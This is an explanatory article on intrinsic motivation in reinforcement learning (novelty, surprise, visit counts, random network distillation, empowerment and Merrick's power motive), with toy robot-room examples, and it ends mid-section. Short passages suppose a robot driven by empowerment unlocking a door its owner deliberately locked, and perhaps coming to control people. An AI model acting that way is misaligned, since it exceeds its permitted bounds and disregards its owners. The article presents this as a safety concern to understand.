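# Intrinsic motivation in artificial agents: curiosity, competence and power drives, and what they mean for safety

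## What is intrinsic motivation in an artificial agent?

Intrinsic motivation in an artificial agent is a reward or drive that the agent's own software computes from its knowledge, its skill or its control over events, regardless of the task people have assigned to it. An agent earns extrinsic reward, by contrast, for accomplishing what a designer or user wants done. For example, a robot arm that scores a point for each block it stacks is earning extrinsic reward. If it also scores a point whenever its camera picks up something its model did not predict, it has a crude kind of curiosity, and it may well earn more reward when a tower collapses than when it stays standing.

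Engineers add intrinsic rewards mostly because many tasks give an agent too little feedback to learn from. These rewards matter for safety because they give the agent something to pursue besides the task.

### Reinforcement learning and the extra reward

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in a *state* (its current situation), takes an *action*, and receives a numerical *reward*. The action also influences the next state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and learning means changing the policy to collect more reward over the long run.

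"Over the long run" usually means a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now. Many agents also learn a *value function*, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow from each state. In an example from Barto's *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), a backgammon program can favour an early move because its value function predicts a win much later. Psychologists would call the win a primary reward and the promising position a secondary one, because the position is rewarding only as a predictor of the win.

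All this works badly when rewards are rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an example that Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, use, the player scores only on finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. An agent that tries actions at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is to add a second term:

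r = r_ext + β · r_int

Here r_ext is the reward for the task, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. (Aubret and colleagues weight both terms, which is equivalent because only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best.) When β = 0, the agent is rewarded only for the task. Barto stresses that the learning process does not depend on where the reward signal comes from. It receives one number per step and adjusts the agent's behavior to increase the reward.

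### Measuring information with a coin

Many intrinsic rewards are amounts of information, so two definitions from information theory come up again and again. *Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is on average:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a bet on heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has zero bits.

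*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about X after learning Y. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land where you can't see it and calls out the result. If she is always right, her call carries one bit of information about the coin. If she is right nine times in ten, whichever way the coin lands, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and her call carries 0.53. If she guesses at random, it carries none.

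The same formula measures an agent's influence if we replace the calls with the agent's actions and the coin with its later sensor readings. Zero bits means that the agent's choices make no difference to what it later observes.

### From hunger to curiosity

The psychology of intrinsic motivation began with a dispute over the role of bodily drives. In the 1940s, Clark Hull's drive theory traced all behaviour to bodily deficits such as hunger, thirst and pain. According to the theory, reducing a deficit was rewarding, and anything else became rewarding only by association with such a reduction.

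Barto describes some of the animal findings that did not fit this view. Hungry rats chose to explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, rats crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned association with primary rewards such as food is a poor explanation, because a secondary reward stops motivating behavior unless the primary reward continues to accompany it, while the chance to explore remains motivating on its own. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to connect exploring with food.

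Some theorists added new drives to the theory, one for exploring and another for manipulating objects. Robert White objected in 1959 that this stretched the word "drive" too far. Curiosity doesn't arise from a deficit in any bodily tissue, and no single act satisfies it as a meal satisfies hunger. An exploring animal also often seeks more novelty, but if reward came from reducing the exploratory drive, the animal should find boredom rewarding. White proposed grouping these urges as competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later built a theory of motivation around competence and self-determination (roughly, the sense that one's actions are one's own).

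Daniel Berlyne asked which properties of a thing make it interesting, and proposed that moderate novelty appeals most. A 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise is consistent with this. They let rats run in a figure-eight track whose two loops had walls of differing visual complexity. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later moved to the more complex one, and the reverse rarely happened, perhaps because familiarity had made the plainer loop too simple to hold their interest. Human infants also preferred stimuli of intermediate complexity in a 2012 study by Kidd and colleagues. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) reports that result, but it also describes an equally large literature in which rats, monkeys and people avoid what is new, so animals do not always seek novelty.

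Berlyne also introduced the term *collative variables* for properties such as novelty, surprisingness, complexity and ambiguity. To collate is to compare, and each of these properties depends on a comparison, such as between what an animal perceives and what it expected. A computer can make comparisons of this kind. Berlyne's work leads fairly directly to artificial curiosity, and White's to artificial agents that practise skills.

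### Intrinsic does not mean internal

Ryan and Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfaction and not for some separable outcome. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan apply this definition to a child who does his homework thoroughly. If he does it because he fears his parents will punish him, his motive is external, because the cause lies outside him, and extrinsic, because the homework serves something else. If he does it because he believes it will one day get him the job he dreams of, the cause is internal, but the motive is still extrinsic because the homework still serves something else. He is intrinsically motivated only if he does the maths problems for fun, much as he would play a video game.

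The dream job example shows that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differs from the one between internal and external motivation. Oudeyer and Kaplan complain that computer scientists often confuse the two. The mistake is easy to make because textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show reward coming from "the environment". In an animal, though, the reward signal always arises inside the body, for instance in the dopamine system, even if a pat on the head triggers it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore treat all rewards as internal, so a reward's location can't show whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic.

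Ryan and Deci's own criterion also has a weakness. Oudeyer and Kaplan warn that it can be circular to sort motives by whether an activity serves some further outcome. For a reinforcement learner, the problem would be that every action it learns to take is a way of getting reward, so there is always an outcome beyond the activity. Saying that the pleasure of a puzzle belongs to the puzzle, while a wage for solving it does not, assumes the distinction that the definition was supposed to supply. In an earlier survey, *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007), Oudeyer and Kaplan had judged psychology's accounts "not operational and even sometimes inconsistent" when read in terms of reinforcement learning.

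The replacement they propose, which goes back to Berlyne, is that an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information with one another, "independently of their semantics". The measure may use the mathematical structure of the signals but must ignore what they stand for. For a robot with a battery gauge, a reward for a full battery is internal but not intrinsic, because it depends on that particular channel reporting energy. A reward for any reading that the robot's model did not predict is intrinsic, and it would work just as well if someone rewired the channel to a thermometer.

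This definition turns a vague idea into something one can program. It also means that the reward does not depend on what signals mean, so it is the same for a new toy and an equally surprising broken vase. If anyone cares about the vase, the designer has to account for that separately, through r_ext or by limiting what the robot can do.

### A means for the designer, an end for the agent

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it serves another goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan mention a child who loves tennis and has to cycle to the court, though he doesn't much like cycling. Playing tennis is his final goal, and cycling to the court is an instrumental one.

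The same drive can be a means for the designer of an artificial agent and an end for the agent itself. The designer adds a curiosity reward to improve the agent's later performance on tasks. The agent receives this reward directly, and training pushes it to pursue the reward as an end, without any information about the designer's purpose.

Singh and colleagues made this split explicit in 2009. In their framework a fitness function F scores an agent's whole life from outside, as reproductive success scores an animal's. The agent doesn't learn from F. It learns from a reward function r, and a separate search looks for the r whose learners score best on average across a range of environments:

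r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

where h is the history of one agent's life in one environment. One might guess that the best r simply pays out whenever fitness goes up. It often doesn't.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes in its corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before the food escaped. Its fitness was the number of meals it ate. In the more informative condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps and held food for the next 10,000. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating, but it also gave a smaller penalty when a box was half-open (−0.01) than in the ordinary hungry state (−0.05). Agents with this reward function spent the first 10,000 steps opening boxes for no benefit, then began to eat efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only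 for eating still had to learn, at that point, what boxes were good for.

Agents that played too much neglected to eat. This happened with some of the other reward functions, whose agents kept both boxes open even more often than agents with the best one did. So the intrinsic part of the reward helped only in the right proportion, and finding that proportion took an exhaustive search, even in a world of 36 squares.

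In a later experiment, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues placed an agent in a small maze with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The agent could see the worm only when standing on it, and each time it ate, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent planned on the false assumption that its current observation told it everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function combined eating with a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current position, and weighted the bonus nearly seven times as heavily as eating. The agent with that reward function ate 408.7 worms. The bonus made up for a defect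 in the planner, and Singh and colleagues consider this a major function of intrinsic reward in general.

These are toy worlds, and they show only that such a reward *can* serve a designer who never asked for exploration as such. But they make it easy to see how one behaviour can have two kinds of motive behind it. An agent that gets reward only for eating will also learn to open boxes, because food follows. For that agent, opening boxes is an instrumental goal, and the habit should fade if the food stops for good. The agent with the winning reward function has a reason to open boxes even if no food ever comes. An observer who watched the two for an afternoon might see no difference. (The argument that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, known as instrumental convergence, needs a section of its own.)

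Singh and colleagues go further and conclude that no hard and fast feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Even eating only predicts reproductive success, and play predicts it less directly and less reliably, so they see the difference as one of degree. That seems right for animals, but the line can be firmer for a robot because somebody has decided what its task is. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) bases the distinction on the user's goals. A robot's extrinsic motivations serve to accomplish those goals, and their usefulness shows at once. Its intrinsic motivations serve to acquire knowledge and skills, which become useful only later, when the robot applies them to something the user wants. This delay makes an intrinsic reward hard to evaluate. One method Baldassarre describes is to let a robot play freely with objects, without external goals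 or rewards, and then test it on tasks it has not seen.

Baldassarre also distinguishes motives by what he calls their "time signature". Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back when blood sugar falls. Curiosity about a particular fact goes away for good once the agent has learned the fact, unless it forgets. An agent's curiosity reward therefore changes as it learns, since the same observation yields less reward the second time, and this makes the learning problem harder. A motive that fades for good may be easier to live with than one that keeps returning, but Baldassarre claims this signature firmly only for motives that measure what the agent has learned. Empowerment, a drive for control over what the agent will observe, belongs to a different group in his scheme because it measures properties of the environment or of the agent's actions. Control, unlike a fact, is not something an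 agent learns once, and there is no obvious reason why a drive for it should fade.

What a trained agent pursues as an end can differ from what its reward function rewards. An agent that plans ahead generally evaluates its plans with its learned value function, not the reward function itself. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but, as *Reward Function Design* explains, the two diverge in situations unlike those of training. An agent trained on a curiosity reward may therefore end up valuing something that merely accompanied novelty in its training environment, such as open boxes.

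## What types of intrinsic motivation are there, and how do the taxonomies differ?

Researchers have sorted intrinsic motivations in several ways, often putting the same mechanism in different classes. Much of the disagreement arises because they use different criteria. Some sort by what the agent compares, others by whether the reward measures something the agent is learning, and others by the quantity of information that the reward approximates.

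### One robot, four objects

Imagine a robot with an arm and a camera that has spent a week in one room. This morning someone left a rattle there, a toy the robot has never seen. A screen on the wall shows static, with every pixel changing at random. The robot can sometimes open a drawer, succeeding on two tries in ten yesterday and five in ten today. The room also has a locked door, and the robot knows that the key on the hook beside it opens the lock.

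If the robot is rewarded for novelty (how much an observation differs from its stored experience), it goes to the rattle, because its memory holds nothing similar. Whether the screen also attracts it depends on how the memory works. Every frame of static is new if the memory compares images pixel by pixel, but the screen becomes familiar within minutes if the memory keeps a compressed summary, such as "grey speckle".

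If the robot is rewarded for surprise (how far an observation departs from its model's prediction), it will watch the screen of static. The rattle surprises it too, but only until it has learned how the rattle moves and sounds. Static is unpredictable, so the prediction error stays high for as long as the robot watches, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

If the robot is instead rewarded for learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error, it ignores the screen, where its errors never fall, and plays with the rattle, where they fall with every shake. The locked door gives no reward either, because the robot already predicts that pushing it will do nothing.

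A reward for getting better at reaching goals favors the drawer, because the robot's success rate there rose by 30 percentage points in a day. However, Oudeyer and Kaplan also list a competence reward that is highest for the goals an agent is worst at. If the key were removed, a robot with that reward could pull at the door handle indefinitely, much as the surprise-seeker watches static.

Empowerment (how much the robot's actions can influence what it later observes) favours the door. The robot has no influence over the static. It can move the rattle and, half the time, the drawer, but unlocking the door would let it reach a whole new set of outcomes. This holds only if there is a key and the robot plans far enough ahead to use it.

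Finally, suppose the robot's user offers one point for lifting the rattle, three for opening the drawer and ten for going through the door. The computer scientist Kathryn Merrick uses "power motive" to mean a preference for high-payoff goals. A robot with this motive also heads for the door, but it does so for the ten points. If the user moves those points to the drawer, the robot goes there instead, while the empowerment-seeker keeps working on the lock.

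### Sorting by what the agent compares

Oudeyer and Kaplan set out their typology in 2007 and revised it a year later. They sort types of intrinsic motivation by what the agent compares, in keeping with their definition of the term.

In *knowledge-based* models, the agent compares what it expected with what it then observed. Surprise and learning progress are both examples. In *competence-based* models, the agent measures how close it came to a goal it set itself. In *morphological* models, it compares signals that arrive at the same moment, without using its past experience. One example is a reward for synchronicity, which is high when many sensor channels vary together. A robot shaking a rattle gets a high reward because it sees, hears and feels the same rhythm. The reward is low for static on a screen, because the pixels vary independently.

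Oudeyer and Kaplan also distinguish adaptive motivation from fixed motivation. An adaptive motive gives the same situation a different value at different points in the agent's development, typically because the reward depends on a model that the agent is learning. Morphological motives are typically fixed. For example, the hundredth shake of the rattle is as synchronous as the first, so it earns the same reward.

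Oudeyer and Kaplan put knowledge and competence in separate classes because the ability to predict what happens is sometimes only loosely related to the ability to bring it about. A robot may predict perfectly that a firm pull opens a drawer and still be unable to grip the handle. Baldassarre adds a practical reason. If a robot uses its prediction errors to choose which skill to practise, the predictor may finish learning too early or too late, because it learns at a different speed from the controller that moves the arm. Measuring competence directly avoids this mismatch.

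The typology was also a way to find motives that nobody had built. Oudeyer and Kaplan wrote down simple measures and varied them, and they found that researchers had hardly explored the competence-based models. One variation replaces a reward proportional to prediction error with a reward proportional to its reciprocal. This creates a motive for familiarity, and a robot with that motive would stay in front of a blank wall. Oudeyer and Kaplan still count it as intrinsic, so on their definition an intrinsic motivation need not lead to exploration.

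### New but not surprising

Oudeyer and Kaplan call a reward for large prediction errors "predictive novelty motivation", but on the definitions used for the robot above, it is a reward for surprise. Many studies use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) object to this in *Novelty or Surprise?*, arguing that the two are closely related but very different.

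Surprise and novelty can each occur without the other. Suppose the drawer has always opened, and today it sticks. The robot has seen the drawer closed hundreds of times, so the sight isn't novel, but it is surprising because the robot's model predicted an open drawer. Now suppose the robot has often stacked three blocks and adds a fourth. It has never seen this tower before, but its model may have predicted it exactly, in which case the tower is novel but not surprising.

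Baldassarre distinguishes novelty from surprise by mechanism. An agent can detect novelty in one step, by checking its memory, but to detect surprise it must first make a prediction and then compare it with what happened. He also connects the two to different parts of the brain. The hippocampus responds strongly to unfamiliar objects and triggers the release of dopamine, which helps to store them in memory. Unexpected events activate the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals from the retina, and on one theory the dopamine that follows helps the animal learn which of its actions caused the event.

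There is also some human evidence for separating novelty from surprise. *Novelty is not surprise* fits a learning model to people's choices in a task that required a sequence of decisions. It defines surprise as how unexpected the next state is, given the current state and the chosen action, and novelty as how rarely that state has occurred, whatever the person expected. Novelty drove people to explore, while surprise changed how fast they learned. If that holds beyond this task, a robot that seeks out surprises would not imitate human curiosity well, though it may still explore well.

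Even this definition of novelty is open to dispute, because it equates novelty with rarity. Aubret and colleagues report an objection from Barto and colleagues that a wedding is rare and memorable, but not novel to a guest who has been to several. Barto and colleagues instead consider something novel when nothing in memory is similar enough to it.

### Does something have to be learning?

A robot can also count its visits to each state and receive a bonus for going to the less visited ones. This bonus is one of the simplest ways to make an agent explore, and the taxonomies differ on where it belongs.

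Baldassarre's main division is between motivations whose reward measures the knowledge of a learning component of the agent, which he calls *epistemic*, and those whose reward does not. An epistemic motivation needs a source whose knowledge it measures, a mechanism that measures it, and a target that uses the result. For instance, the source may be a network that predicts camera images, and the target may be the controller of a robot arm. He divides epistemic motivations by source into novelty-based (the source is a memory), prediction-based (a predictor) and competence-based (a skill).

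Baldassarre excludes visit counts from the epistemic class because a count records how often the robot has encountered the drawer, not how well it has memorised it. He concedes that a counter is a kind of memory, and later in the same paper he uses count-based methods to illustrate novelty-driven exploration, so even he doesn't classify them consistently.

Aubret and colleagues put counts somewhere else again, under surprise. They define three types, each as a mutual information, the same quantity that measured how much a friend's call reveals about a coin:

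- Surprise is I(S′; Φ | h, S, A), the information that the next state S′ gives about the parameters Φ of the agent's model, given its history h, its current state S and its action A.
- Novelty is I(S; Z), the information shared between states S and the agent's internal representations Z of them.
- Skill learning is I(G; u(T)), the information shared between the agent's goal G and some part u of the trajectory T that follows, usually the states it reaches. It is high when an onlooker could tell from where the agent went which goal it was pursuing.

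In this scheme, state counts are a form of surprise because the "model" can be a model of how often each state occurs. This model gives rare states a low probability, so the agent learns something about the frequencies when it encounters one.

Aubret and colleagues class the count bonus, 1/√N, as surprise, but they list the density reward, −log ρ(s), under novelty, where ρ(s) is the estimated share of time the agent spends in state s. In a small world, both rewards can be computed from the same tally, and they always rank states in the same order. If the robot has looked at objects 100 times, once at the rattle and 25 times at the drawer, the count bonus is 1 for the rattle and 0.2 for the drawer, while the density reward is about 6.6 bits for the rattle and 2 bits for the drawer.

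The count bonus shrinks towards zero as visits accumulate. But the density reward depends only on each object's share of the robot's attention, so a robot that divides its attention equally among the four objects earns two bits per look for as long as it runs.

These placings affect what one concludes from experiments. Aubret and colleagues judge that novelty-based methods explore better than surprise-based ones, partly from published scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the two highest scores they list under surprise, about 10,000 and 8,152 points, come from methods whose rewards, according to their inventors, roughly track visit counts. Reclassify the count-like methods as novelty, and the best remaining score under surprise is 2,276. The gap between the classes then looks much wider, though no algorithm has changed. (The scores come from training runs of very different lengths, and the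 10,000 comes from a single run, so they are a rough guide at best.)

Random network distillation, one of those two methods, shows why the sorting is hard. A network learns to reproduce the output of a second network whose connections are random and fixed. The reward is the first network's error, which falls as the agent sees similar images again. This error has the form of a prediction error, but the network predicts nothing about the future, and the error indicates how familiar an image is. Baldassarre describes the method as a way to compute novelty, while Aubret and colleagues list it under surprise.

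### One loop, several motives

The taxonomies disagree even more about where empowerment belongs. Oudeyer and Kaplan list it among the knowledge-based models, but it fits awkwardly there because it doesn't involve comparing a prediction with an outcome. Baldassarre excludes it from the epistemic class but suggests a use for it in skill learning, because an agent that has no task can use states with high empowerment as targets.

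Aubret and colleagues' definition of skill learning is close to empowerment. If choosing a goal counts as a single long action, both concern the information that flows from the agent's choices to the states that follow. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes one of Aubret and colleagues' examples of skill learning, a 2016 method by Gregor and colleagues, as a way to approximate empowerment.

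Biehl and colleagues don't sort the motives into classes. They describe one agent into which several motives fit. At each step the agent

1. updates its beliefs about the world from what it has sensed and done,
2. predicts what would follow from each possible sequence of actions,
3. gives each sequence a score, and
4. takes the first action of the best sequence, or chooses at random in a way that favours high scores.

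The motive enters only at the scoring step. It is a function 𝔐(d, a) that maps the agent's predictions, d, and a sequence of actions, a, to a single number.

Their starting point was active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which perception and action both minimise a quantity called free energy. Papers on the theory suggest that only one scoring function, "expected free energy", is compatible with it. Biehl and colleagues show that others can take its place:

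- empowerment
- predictive information, which is how much past sensor readings reveal about future ones
- knowledge seeking, which is how much the agent expects to learn about its environment

The functions also share parts. One published version of expected free energy contains a term identical to the knowledge-seeking reward.

In this formal result about which parts fit together, Biehl and colleagues assume that a motive depends only on the agent's current beliefs and not on the raw record of its past, so a bonus computed directly from a log of visits doesn't qualify as it stands. Still, the construction shows that a curious agent can differ very little from one that seeks control. Two robots could have the same beliefs about the room and the same planning method, and differ only in one function that leads one to the rattle and the other to the door.

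### Where power and other people fit

Neither Oudeyer and Kaplan nor Baldassarre has a class for power. This is a little surprising, because Oudeyer and Kaplan trace competence-based motivation to psychologists who thought people are driven by the degree of control they have over "other people, external objects and themselves". In the computational version, a goal is any configuration of its sensors and motors that the robot sets out to reach, so other people are included only as a source of sensor readings.

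Merrick took three motives from human psychology: achievement, affiliation and power. *Review of Intrinsic Motivation in Simulation-based Game Testing* describes the model she built with Kamran Shafi. An achievement-motivated agent prefers goals with a moderate chance of success and neglects those that are nearly certain or nearly hopeless. A power-motivated agent prefers goals with a high payoff, while an affiliation-motivated agent prefers a low payoff to avoid competing with power-motivated agents. In the room, the achievement-motivated robot would work on the drawer, which opens half the time, and the affiliation-motivated robot would pick up the one-point rattle.

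These motives distinguish agents by which goals they prefer, not by what they learn or compare. So it is doubtful whether the power and affiliation motives are intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, because both depend on the meaning of one particular signal, the payoff. The affiliation motive is also a simplistic model of sociability. Roohi and colleagues ask whether "seek low rewards" describes affiliation in general or only in the simplified societies where researchers tested it.

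A wish to dominate others is different from both empowerment and Merrick's power motive. Roohi and colleagues note that research on video game players treats domination as one of five main motives, but they found no AI research specifically on it as of 2018. They suggest that empowerment may be related, since an agent that can dominate others has more ways to control its social environment. This is plausible, and it would mean that a robot could come to control people even if its reward didn't refer to them, but their review presents the link as a possibility rather than an observation. A survey from the same year, *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, also argues that the field needs to study motivation in a social context.

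Roohi and colleagues also complain about the vocabulary. In one of Merrick's models, a reward for "competence" depends on how wrong the agent's reward predictions are. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the first artificial curiosity systems in the early 1990s, bases "curiosity" on the same signal. Learning progress has a similar problem. Oudeyer and Kaplan class it as knowledge-based when it refers to predictions, while a robotics review, *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, defines competence-based motivation as a signal derived from the robot's learning progress. The name of a type is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do, and it is safer to look at what the reward measures:

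| Type | What it measures | Does it fade with learning? | Does it need a goal? | Does it refer to other agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Difference from stored experience | Yes, unless the agent forgets | No | No |
| Visit count | How often the agent has met a state | Yes, with each visit | No | No |
| Surprise | Gap between prediction and observation | Only where the agent can learn to predict | No | No |
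| Learning progress in prediction | Fall in prediction error | Yes | No | No |
| Competence progress | Rise in success at a self-set goal | Yes, once the agent masters the goal | Yes | No |
| Synchronicity | Correlation between sensor channels at one moment | No | No | No |
| Empowerment | Possible influence of actions on later observations | No, though the agent's estimate can change | No | Not by definition |
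| Achievement (Merrick) | Chance of success, with a preference for moderate odds | Yes, once success is nearly certain | Yes | No |
| Affiliation (Merrick) | Payoff of a goal, with a preference for low payoffs | No | Yes | Indirectly, by avoiding competition |
| Power motive (Merrick) | Payoff of a goal, with a preference for high payoffs | No | Yes | Not directly |

None of these taxonomies classifies motives by the harm they could lead to, and their classes are a poor guide to that harm. Oudeyer and Kaplan's knowledge-based class includes the robot that plays with the rattle until it has learned all it can and then loses interest, the robot that wastes electricity staring at static, and the robot that unlocks the door and may enter an area its owner had deliberately locked.

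## How do rewards for novelty and surprise work, and how do they fail?

Rewards for novelty and surprise are meant to shrink as an agent becomes familiar with something, so that it moves on to what it doesn't yet know. Researchers compute these rewards in several ways, and the formula largely determines what the agent explores and for how long.

### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

With an adjustable weight β, the visit-count bonus becomes

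r_int = β / √n

where n is the number of visits (β is 1 in the examples below). The square root comes from statistics. An average over n samples typically misses the truth by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent may still be about that state.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier algorithm that uses this bonus and has a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour. The paper also cites Kolter and Ng's result that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/n can't provide such a guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

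Counting fails when states are camera images, since almost no image ever occurs twice. Bellemare and colleagues' solution is the *pseudo-count*. It uses a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images the agent has seen so far. The method reads off the probability ρ of an image, trains the model on that image once, and reads off the new probability ρ′. If the model were an ordinary tally, the two numbers would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the count for this image and n is the count for all images. Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

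N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.10, which is far too high for a real image but keeps the arithmetic simple. If training on the image once more raises the probability to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9 and the image is fairly familiar. If the probability instead rises to 0.19, the pseudo-count is only 0.9, because the model still had a lot to learn about the image.

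Bellemare and colleagues tried this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and rose with later crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but the more common event had the higher pseudo-count.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explains that for the method to work, training the density model on an image must never lower that image's probability, because the pseudo-count would then be negative. The model must also learn more slowly over time.

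### Prediction error

To compute surprise, an agent needs a forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. If the model predicts raw pixels, most of its error can come from things that don't matter. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so the agent stays curious about them.

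Their method therefore makes its predictions in a learned summary of the image:

1. An encoder φ turns each image into a short list of numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took in between. The encoder and the inverse model train together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps to identify the action, such as the position of the agent's own arm. It has no reason to keep the leaves.
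3. A forward model predicts the next features, φ̂, from the current features and the action.
4. The reward is the squared prediction error, scaled by a constant η:

r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next state.

Agents can learn a surprising amount from this kind of reward alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, rewarding them only for prediction error and not for game score. Agents using inverse-model features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a version of *Pong* where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually grew so long that the game emulator broke down.

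Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because game designers lead players onward by showing them new things. That seems right, and it is a reason not to expect the same result in environments that weren't designed for exploration. There were exceptions even among the Atari games, and in some a curious agent did worse than one acting at random.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) needs no forward model. Its reward is the error of the predictor network f̂ in copying the fixed random network f on the current image x:

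r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a predictor can be wrong. It may have seen too few similar examples, its target may be random, it may lack necessary information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find the best predictor. Only a shortage of examples indicates novelty. In random network distillation (RND), the target is a fixed function of the image and the predictor is complex enough to represent it, so errors no longer come from a random target or from a predictor that lacks information or is too simple.

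RND's reward would vanish if the predictor learned to copy the random network on *every* image, including images the agent had never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this with handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured the error on unseen examples of that other digit. The error fell as the predictors were trained on more examples of that digit, so they had not learned to copy the network everywhere. But the fading of the reward remains a concern in long training runs. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) names this fading through generalisation as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with its sensitivity to how the random network is initialised.

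### Information gain

Counts and errors are indirect signs that an agent has something left to learn. *Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If w is the probability the agent gave a hypothesis before the observation, and w′ is its probability afterwards, then

IG = Σ w′ log(w′/w)

summed over all the hypotheses. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal odds. If it lands tails, the agent knows that the coin is fair and has gained one bit. If it lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises to two thirds, a gain of only about 0.08 bits. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, further tosses remain unpredictable but yield no information gain at all.

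This is close to what one would want from curiosity, but computing it exactly for a complex model is usually impractical. Bellemare and colleagues use an approximation, *prediction gain*, which is log ρ′ − log ρ. They prove for a broad class of density models that

IG ≤ PG ≤ 1/N̂

Information gain, measured with natural logarithms, shrinks at least as fast as 1/N̂. Kolter and Ng's result implies that a bonus proportional to it can fade too early for near-optimal exploration. Bellemare and colleagues note that planning for the sum of *future* information gains avoids this problem, though this is even harder to compute.

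### The noisy-TV problem in numbers

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward learning progress, the fall in error from one observation to the next:

r_int = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

An example shows why this differs so much from rewarding the error. Suppose a robot is in a room with a screen that shows heads or tails at random and a door that opens whenever the robot pushes it. The robot's model gives a probability p for heads before each showing, and for the door opening before each push. The error is (1 − p)² if that outcome happens and p² if it doesn't.

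For the screen, the best possible p is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 whatever appears. For the door, p starts at 0.5 as well, but say that it rises by 0.1 with every push:

| Try | Error at the screen | Error at the door | Progress at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
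| 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 |

After pushing the door once, an error-seeking robot prefers the screen and never has a reason to leave. A thousand looks at the screen earn it 250 points, and a reward for error can keep accumulating without limit. A progress-seeking robot earns nothing from the screen, so it stays with the door until it has learned how the door behaves, then goes elsewhere. The door earns it a total of 0.25 points, equal to its initial error, because a reward for progress is limited by how much there is to learn.

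In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested how a television affected curious agents in a 3D maze of nine rooms. Each agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received one point for reaching it. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, but agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents with both rewards still learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough.

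### What defeats each remedy

Counting visits doesn't solve the problem, as Pathak and colleagues point out, unless the count treats all frames of static as alike.

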